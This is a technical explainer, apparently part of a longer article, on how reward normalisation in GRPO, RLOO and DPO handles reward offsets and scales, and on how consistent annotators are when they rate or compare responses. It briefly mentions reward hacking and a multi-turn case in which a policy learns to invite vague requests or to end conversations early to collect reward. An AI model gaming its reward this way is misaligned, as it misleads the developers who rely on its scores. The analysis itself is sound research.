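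The leave-one-out method, usually called RLOO, extends the idea to n responses by using the average reward of the other n − 1 as each response's baseline. Given one response of each kind, the advantages are +10 and −10 on the dosage prompt and +1 and −1 on the other two, with or without the extra 6 points on C. Offsets cancel in every sample, but differences in units between prompts remain. The same is true when the baseline is the mean of the whole group, including the response itself. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that using this mean only multiplies the leave-one-out advantages by (n − 1)/n, which a change of learning rate can undo.

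All this assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. Some developers break this assumption with a bonus for differing from the rest, to stop the policy repeating itself. The other responses' rewards then depend on the response being scored, so their average is no longer a neutral baseline. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting this average penalises a response for raising the others' rewards. In groups of two, a bonus for the distance between the responses cancels out. The researchers trained a model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, using two samples per question. With the group average as the baseline, its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected baseline reduced it to 0.08.

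### GRPO and the division by the standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Subtracting the mean removes c(x). Dividing by the standard deviation removes a(x), because multiplying all the rewards by a factor multiplies their standard deviation by the same factor. The results below for the three prompts use one response of each kind per group, with the true rewards for A and B and the shifted rewards for C.

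| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the drug dosage | 8 and −2 | 3 | 5 | +1 and −1 |
| B, the limerick | 5 and 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| C, the vague request | 7 and 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a gap of 10 and a gap of 1 identical. In groups of two, only the sign of the difference is left, as Gao and colleagues observe. Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the responses to a prompt but not its overall size. For example, three responses that give the right dose and one that gives a dangerous dose receive the same advantages as three lively limericks and one flat one. This happens whether the developer obtained the rewards from ratings, from rubrics or by asking people for dollar amounts.

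This can reverse the choice between the careful and the polished policy. Suppose a single parameter moves the network from one towards the other, and each group contains one response of each kind. The leave-one-out advantages of the polished responses are −10, +1 and +1, which sum to −8, so the update moves towards the careful policy. Under GRPO they are −1, +1 and +1, which sum to +1, so the update moves towards the policy that gives the dangerous dose.

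Most evidence on dropping the division by the standard deviation comes from mathematics problems, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every problem matters equally, these rewards are already comparable across problems, and the division removes that comparability. When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is small for very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, explain that with large groups the division changes the objective from the average of p to the average of 2 arcsin √p. An extra percentage point of success then counts 2.3 times as much on a problem the policy solves 5 percent of the time as on one it solves half the time.

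Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for a Llama model. Problems with solve rates below 10 or above 90 percent would supply 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 percent with it. With groups of eight, a common size, the shift is smaller, from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because eight answers to such a problem are often all right or all wrong and then contribute nothing.

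In a simulated training run, they also found that the hardest quarter of problems reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This suggests that the division helps with hard problems, but the run involved no language model. Each of its 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so progress on one never lowered the solve rate on another.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the division by the standard deviation in a variant called Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Its reasoning performance held up, and its wrong answers became much shorter. However, they also removed a division by response length, which is the likelier cause of the shorter answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation. Every success was worth 1 in both their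 experiment and the simulation, so neither measured the harm from erasing a genuine difference of 10 to 1, and the case for that harm rests on the algebra.

Dividing by the standard deviation can be worth keeping when the units are unreliable. If annotators without medical training had shrunk the dosage gap from 10 to 1, GRPO would train exactly as it would on the true rewards. Giving every prompt equal weight is a tolerable default when a developer doesn't know what the weights should be. But the division gives near-ties the same weight as large differences. Two limericks that score 5.00 and 4.99 also receive +1 and −1, so slight noise in the reward model can count as much as a dangerous dose. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

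Normalising over a whole batch avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues note that this is more common in reinforcement learning. In the example, the centred rewards are ±5, ±0.5 and ±0.5, with a common standard deviation of about 2.9. Dividing by it gives ±1.7 for the dosage prompt and ±0.17 for the other two, which preserves the 10 to 1 ratio.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) proposes a different transformation, which replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Offsets cancel because both answers share the prompt, but large gaps shrink. If we use the better response as the reference and the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability, replacing the dangerous dose with the right one raises the reward from almost 0 to 0.5. Replacing the flat limerick with the livelier one raises it from 0.27 to 0.5, so the ratio of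 the gains falls from 10 to about 2.2. The paper presents this flattening as protection against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to get very high scores. But it also leaves little difference in reward between a serious error and a moderate one.

### How the drift penalty turns units into probabilities

The penalty for drifting from the reference policy π₀ makes the units matter even when prompts share no parameters. For one prompt, the quantity that training maximises is

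Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]

Define Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting these into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π\*(y|x)]

The remaining sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. It adds that the prompt term can still affect the variance of the gradient during training.

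To see what the units do, divide the probability of one response by that of another:

π\*(y₁|x)/π\*(y₂|x) = π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x) × exp[(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β]

With β = 1, the gap of 1 between the limericks multiplies the odds of the better one by e, or about 2.7. Doubling the rewards on B makes the gap 2 and the multiplier about 7.4. Halving β for that prompt alone has the same effect. In general, multiplying a prompt's rewards by a(x) is equivalent to training on that prompt with a penalty coefficient of β/a(x).

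If the reference policy gives both limericks equal probability, the change raises the better one from 73 to 88 percent, which hardly matters. Rescaling matters a great deal for the dosage prompt, where the true reward gap of 10 raises the probability of the right dose from 50 to 99.995 percent. If A's rewards are divided by 10, training raises that probability only to 73 percent. The policy then gives the dangerous dose in more than a quarter of its answers, and no other prompt benefits.

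Whitfill and Slocum describe the drift penalty as equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Under a fixed limit, more drift on one prompt leaves less for the others, and prompts with larger reward units get a larger share. GRPO's division also affects these shares when the developer applies the drift penalty separately from the rescaled rewards. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation is then like multiplying β by that standard deviation. At the start, when both responses are equally likely, the standard deviation is 5 on the dosage prompt and 0.5 on the limerick prompt. Relative to the true rewards, the penalty is therefore ten times as strong on the dosage prompt, where an error is most dangerous.

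### DPO

DPO uses the formula for π\* in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two responses, and they can train the policy directly by minimising

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

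DPO therefore never needs a reward level. The units of reward still matter, and as in any Bradley-Terry fit, they are comparable across prompts only if the noise is equal. If untrained annotators shrink the dosage gap to 1, the policy gives the same 27 percent of dangerous answers.

A single label carries little information about importance. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the gradient depends on how wrongly the current policy orders it. At the start, the policy equals π₀, so all the log ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether it compares dosages or limericks. Whitfill and Slocum's variant replaces the win or loss with a stated dollar amount, which gives the pairs different targets.

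A policy trained with DPO gives each response the score β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], but the level of the scores for each prompt is only a convention. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the better answers to A, B and C would score 0.69, 0.38 and 0.38. The good limerick and the better reply to "make it better" get the same score, although their true values are 5 and 1, so these scores are no use for selecting responses across prompts.

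### Offsets that attach to the format of a response

In the algebra so far, the offset c(x) depends only on the prompt. But a reward model reads the prompt and the response together, so the offset it learns may also depend on the response. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider training data in which every response has the format that its prompt requested. If prompts asking for technical articles happen to get a high offset, the model may learn to give high rewards to anything that looks like a technical article. During reinforcement learning, the policy may then write a technical article when the user wanted an advertisement, and get a high reward for it. The reward model is then misranking responses to the same prompt, which harms every method, including best-of-n.

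In one paper's example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored a technical article at −3.01, above an advertisement at −3.15. The paper adds a second output to the reward model, read at the end of the prompt, that learns to predict the average reward of the responses. During training, a penalty keeps the rewards close to this prediction, and the developer subtracts the prediction before reinforcement learning. The new reward model scored the advertisement at −4.19 and the article at −5.76. Training with the penalty must have changed what the network learned, because the subtraction takes the same amount off every response to a prompt and so can't reverse their order.

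The results after reinforcement learning were mixed. Compared with ordinary RLHF on the same Llama model, the score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, rose from 29.5 to 31.6. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 43.8, and the score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent. Combining the method with a correction for response length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67. The example shows that an offset can distort the order within a prompt, but this way of removing the offset also removes some useful information.

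### When one turn decides the next prompt

In a conversation, c(x) no longer cancels, because the policy's first reply influences which prompt comes next. The same is true of a coding agent, whose first action determines which files or error messages it deals with later.

A user might open with "I need some help with a poem." The policy can ask what the poem is about, and the user then sends Prompt B, the request for a limerick. Or it can reply "Sure, go ahead", and the user sends Prompt C, "make it better", with nothing attached. Suppose the opening reply earns no reward of its own and the policy then gives the better response in either case. Asking leads to a total reward of 5 and "Sure, go ahead" to a total of 1, so the policy should ask. But if the reward model adds 6 to every response to C, the totals become 5 and 7, and the policy learns to invite vague requests. This happens even though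 the policy still gives the better response to B and to C, and the reward differences between responses to the same prompt are all correct.

A baseline doesn't help here, because it removes only what the two conversations have in common. If the developer samples both conversations from the same opening message, the leave-one-out advantages are +2 for the one that passes through C and −2 for the other.

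Even adding the same constant to the scores for every prompt can do harm if the policy influences the number of turns. If we subtract 6 from all scores, the better answers to B and C are worth −1 and −5, so a policy that can end the conversation after the first message, for a total of 0, will do so.

Some bonuses remain harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let s be the conversation so far, s′ the conversation after the next turn, and γ the factor by which the developer discounts later rewards. A bonus of the form

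F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged for any function Φ that is zero at the end of the conversation. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a whole conversation, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −Φ of the opening message, which no action can affect. They also proved that for any bonus not of this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

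The 6 points on C would pass this test if the reward model also subtracted 6 points from the reward for the reply that leads to C. This corresponds to γ = 1, with Φ set to −6 at C and 0 everywhere else. The −6 then cancels the +6 for answering C, so the total is 1 again. Nothing in same-prompt comparisons would lead a reward model to make that subtraction.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of reasoning into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each source of data, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, and for each use of the reward, which changes would leave the result the same. A source is good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. For example, adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't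 affect same-prompt comparisons or the result of single-turn training, but it generally does affect the result of multi-turn training.

Changing what annotators compare can restore the invariance. If annotators compare whole conversations that start from the same message, and the reward model gives each conversation one score, any undetected offset depends only on that first message, which the policy can't affect. A developer can also take fragments of recorded conversations and train the policy on the next reply alone. Each fragment then acts as an ordinary prompt, so its offset cancels, but training ignores how the reply affects the rest of the conversation.

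The table shows how an error in the reward model's levels or units affects each method. Every row except the last assumes that the policy's actions don't affect which prompt comes next and that offsets depend only on the prompt.

| Method | Does a wrong level c(x) change the result? | Does a wrong unit a(x) change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | No |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | Not on average, but a baseline that misses the offset leaves more noise | Yes |
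| PPO with a learned value function | Not the optimum, but it can change the policy that training reaches | Yes |
| Leave-one-out, or GRPO without the division | No, it cancels in every group | Yes |
| GRPO with the division | No | No, but correct units are lost as well |
| DPO | No, the level cancels from the loss | Yes, if annotators' noise varies between prompts |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | Yes, unless the offsets have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes |

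## How consistent are annotators when they compare and when they rate?

People agree about as much when they rate language models' responses one at a time as when they choose between them. Comparison has a clearer advantage on simple tasks such as judging sizes or distances. It also removes differences in how people use a rating scale, which a single annotator can't do by rating more carefully. Any remaining inconsistency carries over into the rewards.

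### Four sources of error

Two ratings of the same limerick can differ for four reasons. An annotator who reads it twice may give it a 5 and then a 4, which is noise. One annotator may give a 6 to anything decent while another saves 6 for excellent work, which is a difference in scale use. An annotator may become stricter after reading twenty good limericks, which is drift. And one annotator may care about wit and another about metre, which is real disagreement about quality.

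We can write annotator j's rating at time t as

h = a_j [q(x,y) + d_j(x,y) + ε] + b_j + m_j(t)

where q is the quality on which annotators would agree on average, d_j is annotator j's personal departure from it, ε is noise and m_j(t) is drift. Scale use appears as a leniency b_j and a stretch a_j, which is positive. If the annotator judges both responses to a prompt at the same moment, the difference is

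a_j [q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂) + d_j(x,y₁) − d_j(x,y₂) + ε₁ − ε₂]

Leniency and drift cancel. The stretch can't change the sign, so it doesn't affect which response wins. Noise and real disagreement remain.

| Source of error | Does a same-prompt comparison cancel it? |
|---|---|
| Noise in one person's judgement | No, both responses contribute some |
| Differences in scale use | Yes, as far as the winner is concerned |
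| Drift over a session | Yes, if the annotator sees both responses together |
| Real disagreement about quality | No |

Having one annotator judge both responses can improve accuracy a lot. Suppose the two limericks differ by 1 point, each judgement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leniency varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 1. If two different annotators rate one limerick each, the better one gets the higher rating 74 percent of the time. If one annotator judges both, their leniency cancels out and the figure rises to 92 percent. A developer can get the same benefit from ratings by having one annotator rate both responses, as in HelpSteer2, and subtracting one rating from the other. However, the difference doesn't show how good either response is.

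Allowing ties in comparisons brings back differences in scale use, because annotators differ in how large a gap they need before they prefer one response to the other. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63 percent of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed well.

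### Noise and drift in one person's ratings

Asking an annotator the same question twice directly measures how consistent they are. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers rate how positive English words and short phrases are, from −4 to 4. Some workers rated 180 of the terms again, a few minutes to a few days later. They changed 37 percent of these ratings, by an average of 1.27 points. Counting the unchanged ratings too, the average change was about half a point.

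Workers changed their answers more often when the interval was longer. Pure noise would be the same after five minutes as after two days, so the increase points to drift. One plausible cause, given in *You are an expert annotator* (2024), is that annotators reinterpret part of the scale after seeing more examples. But workers may also have remembered their first answer when the interval was short, which would produce the same pattern.

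In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average when repeated, and never by more than one point. Relative to the length of the scale, the crowd workers' ratings changed by roughly as much, although similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad mainly wanted to test an alternative called best-worst scaling, in which the annotator sees four items and names the best and the worst. If P is the best of P, Q, R and S, and S is the worst, those two answers give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but Q and R. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

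Agreement between annotators is a poor test of this method. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that when two items are nearly equal, annotators should split between them, because the split gives the items similar scores. Researchers therefore use split-half reliability. They randomly divide the answers into two halves, compute a set of scores from each, and correlate the two sets.

With equal numbers of answers for 3,207 terms, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a split-half reliability of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult items such as positive phrases containing a negation (for example, "nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

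This is strong evidence for short phrases, but it applies only partly to language models' responses. Annotators have to read four items to answer a best-worst question but only one to give a rating, and this difference matters more when each item is several paragraphs long. The researchers also drew each group of four from the whole list, so the annotators' answers put every term on one scale. If each group contained four responses to one prompt, the answers would only compare responses to the same prompt, and each prompt would again have its own free constant.

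### When every annotator has a different scale

Developers often correct for scale use by subtracting each annotator's average rating, and sometimes also dividing by the standard deviation. This requires many ratings per annotator, and it works only if people's scales differ only by a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give an example where they don't, in which one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9. Many researchers have concluded that, without assumptions about people's scales, only each person's ranking of the items is informative.

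Wang and Shah proved that ratings contain a little more information than each annotator's ranking. Suppose two limericks are worth 5 and 4, and two annotators rate one each, assigned at random. The lenient annotator adds 3 points to whatever she reads, and the strict one subtracts 3. Neither sees both limericks, so neither can rank them. The limerick with the higher score is always the lenient annotator's, which is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule beats a coin toss for every possible pair of increasing scales.

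A rule with some randomness does. It picks the higher-scoring item with probability

½ [1 + w(gap)], for example with w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

If the lenient annotator has the better limerick, the scores are 8 and 1, a gap of 7. If she has the worse one, they are 7 and 2, a gap of 5. The gap is larger when the higher-scored limerick is the better one, so the rule picks the higher-scored limerick slightly more often in that case. It is right 93.75 percent of the time in the first case and 8.3 percent in the second, an average of 51 percent. The proof covers any increasing scales, because one annotator's score minus the other's is always larger when the first annotator has the better item.

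The one-percentage-point advantage matters more in principle than in practice. In this noise-free example, a single annotator who read both limericks would always be right. Wang and Shah also restrict their argument to careful work such as peer review, because people who spend only seconds on each question may give scores that contradict their own ranking.

Miscalibration does the most harm to reward levels when annotators specialise. If the lenient annotator rates every limerick and the strict one rates every dosage answer, the difference between them can't be distinguished from an offset c(x) between the prompts, and training with the squared-error loss builds it into the reward model. Assigning annotators at random turns this offset into noise, which shrinks as more people rate each response. If leniency has a standard deviation of 1 point across annotators, averaging three ratings per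 response reduces it to about 0.6.

### Percentages and correlations measure different things

Studies usually report the consistency of comparisons as a percentage and the consistency of ratings as a correlation, and these numbers have different zero points. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins agree 50 percent of the time, whereas the correlation between random ratings is zero. If two annotators' ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, they put a random pair of responses in the same order with probability

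½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.65 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 73 percent of pairs. A reader who saw the correlation for ratings and the percentage for comparisons might think annotators were more consistent when comparing, although both numbers describe the same consistency.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this to more than two annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.43.

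None of these measures corrects for how hard the items are to judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators gave ratings with an average correlation of 0.967. The average was 0.654 for the eight people who rated image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The nine annotators were not necessarily more careful, because correlation also rises when the items differ more in quality. Almost anyone's ratings will correlate highly on a collection that mixes excellent answers with gibberish.

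The same holds for comparisons. Minni and colleagues found that people agreed 90 percent of the time when choosing between two captions for the same image, and 95 percent when the captions were for different images. They attribute the difference to the larger quality gap between captions in the second task, which averaged 2.57 points, compared with 1.16 in the first. When they converted ratings into pairs, leaving out ties, agreement was 85 percent. They take this as evidence that comparing is more reliable than rating, but the evidence is weak because each task had only ten questions and the tasks used different captions.

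A correlation also does not show the errors that matter for reward levels. If one annotator's ratings are always two points higher than another's, the correlation is still 1. To check whether annotators mean the same thing by a 4, a developer has to look at the absolute differences between their ratings.

### Simple tasks with known answers

The best evidence that comparing is less noisy than rating comes from Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to choose the larger item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into choices by comparing the ones each worker gave for consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

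| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Both numbers in a converted pair came from the same worker, so the worker's leniency cancels out in both columns. The advantage of comparing must therefore come mainly from lower noise. The rule about ties probably adds to the advantage on coarse scales, but it can hardly explain the result for distances, where two guesses should rarely be equal. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each and then subtracting.

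Search results and taglines have no correct answers, so the figures for these two tasks measure how often workers contradicted one another. These tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's responses, and comparing reduced contradictions by only 5 and 2 percentage points. On three of the tasks with known answers, the researchers also pooled the judgements of five workers. Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did on all three, but scores gave slightly more accurate estimates of the number of spelling mistakes. Workers finished the comparison version sooner on all seven tasks.

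### Judging language models' responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first paper to compare the two protocols systematically on language models' responses. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Four Mechanical Turk workers from a group of 13 rated each of the 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. Four workers from a separate group of 13 compared each pair and could call the two responses equal.

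The researchers compared one annotator's answers with the combined verdict of the other three. The ratings differed by 1.08 points on average. The comparisons agreed 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". An annotator who ignored the responses would also do fairly well on both measures. About 80 percent of the ratings were 5, 6 or 7, so someone who gave every response a 6 would be within a point of most of them. An annotator who chose at random in the comparisons, saying "equal" as often as it appeared in the majority verdicts, would score about 55 percent.

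Bansal and colleagues then checked whether people also chose the response with the higher average rating. They reported that the two protocols were inconsistent for 58 percent of the human-judged pairs, though their detailed results add up to 59.4 percent. In most of these cases, which made up 45.0 percent of all pairs, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. The protocols produced opposite winners in 14.2 percent of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

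The paper attributes the inconsistency to annotators attending to different qualities when they compare and when they rate. In one example, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately penalised the dense one for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters rewarding density and people who compare favouring accuracy. A few such cases show that attention can shift, but they don't establish a general direction.

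In a further check, annotators saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The order implied by these ratings disagreed with the order from the separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 pairs. Both sets of judgements were ratings, so the answer format alone can't have caused the inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues again suggest that seeing the responses together changes what people notice. But noise could also cause such disagreement, and the experiment didn't repeat the separate ratings to measure how often two rounds would disagree. Inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than consistent ones, which also fits noise, since small errors are enough to reverse a close pair.

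Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one of these complications by having the same people rate and compare responses. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs. The table separates ties from reversals in these results and in those of Bansal and colleagues.

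| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Only one says "equal" | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: ratings against choices, different people | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: ratings against choices, same person | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |

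When a student switched protocols, their two verdicts matched about as often as those of two students who both made comparisons. Neither protocol was clearly more reliable. Kappa for agreement on the winner was 0.40 when students chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the winner from ratings. Choosing directly produced fewer cases where only one of two verdicts was a tie, but more where the verdicts named opposite winners.

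Most of the pairs that caused strong disagreement under one protocol did not do so under the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that rating and comparing may measure different things. That is possible, but each pair had only two annotators, so which pairs look difficult could also depend largely on chance.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each text in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations. The researchers converted every result into a win, loss or tie, so Krippendorff's alpha can be compared directly across the three methods.

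| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Translators were hardly more consistent when choosing between two translations than when marking errors in one at a time. Consistency improved most clearly when they marked errors with both translations in view. When the same mistake occurred in both, the rate at which they marked it the same way rose from 27 to 68 percent for Chinese and from 45 to 79 percent for German. So at least some of the advantage of comparison comes from seeing the alternatives, and a developer can show annotators the alternatives and still collect scores.

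The details of the task can matter as much as the choice of protocol. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries with an average kappa of 0.59. They then moved to a new screen, where they could highlight words and had to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Kappa for the top choice fell to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The annotators had used the old screen for six months, and the task and the screen changed together, so the study can't separate the effect of ranking from that of unfamiliarity with the new setup.

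Gooding and colleagues report that annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries agreed on 72 percent of comparisons, while researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed on 95 percent. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from oversights, although people also give way to one another in discussions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, which can help in studying how much disagreement reflects real differences in taste. But the ratings mix taste with leniency and noise, and separating them would also require the same annotators to rate some responses again.

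The evaluation protocol can also affect which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. They measured how often the selected response beat one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two responses, the ratings-trained model raised this rate by 5.3 points over unselected responses and the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. An evaluation that uses only one protocol may therefore favour the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback.

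### Language models as annotators

Language models acting as judges can be much more sensitive to style when they compare answers than when they rate them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then asked another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its factual content, including any mistakes.

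| Change to the losing answer | Verdict flips when comparing | Verdict flips when scoring from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels what they share but not their differences in style, which may be the most visible differences if the responses are otherwise close. In a second test, judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. Separate scores tied for 85 to 93 percent of the pairs, but judges who compared the answers called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time.

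A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely change its verdict, so a low flip rate alone doesn't prove that scoring is better. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this by pairing a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Without changes in style, the judges usually identified the better answer under both protocols. When the researchers made the worse answer sound assertive, accuracy stayed stable for scores but fell sharply for comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. This is good evidence that scoring was more robust for these judges and this kind of task. The study included no human annotators, and its judges were models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

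Model judges' ratings and comparisons can also disagree. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's were inconsistent for 58 percent of some 42,000 pairs, but the two protocols gave opposite winners for only 9 percent. The other inconsistent pairs were tied under one protocol. Some of those ties reflect a bias towards the first or second response, because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded "equal" when the answer changed. GPT-4 was inconsistent for 50 percent of a much smaller sample.

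High agreement among model judges is weak evidence that they are right. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the probabilities that various language models assigned to each response. Most pairs of models agreed with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed much less with people. Judges that all favour confident prose will make the same mistake on the same pair, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their unanimous judgements will estimate a large difference in quality.

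## What does each judgement cost, and how much does it teach?

Ratings and comparisons give about the same amount of information per judgement about how to rank the responses to one prompt, both in theory and in the best-matched experiment. Comparisons are often quicker, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Only ratings also give information about the level of quality, which the benchmark that developers commonly use for reward models doesn't measure.

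### Counting the labels

Rating k responses to a prompt takes k judgements, and comparing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2. Two responses need two ratings or one comparison, three need three of either, and nine need nine ratings or 36 comparisons.

An annotator who ranks nine responses settles all 36 pairs at once, but the results are not independent. If one limerick ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first must also rank above the third. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, allows for this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. For three responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3 is

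[e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃)] × [e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃)]

With rewards of 5, 4 and 3, the probability of ranking the three responses in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 percent. A developer can fit a reward model to whole rankings this way or split them into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that both methods converge, but fitting whole rankings is more efficient when there is a lot of data.

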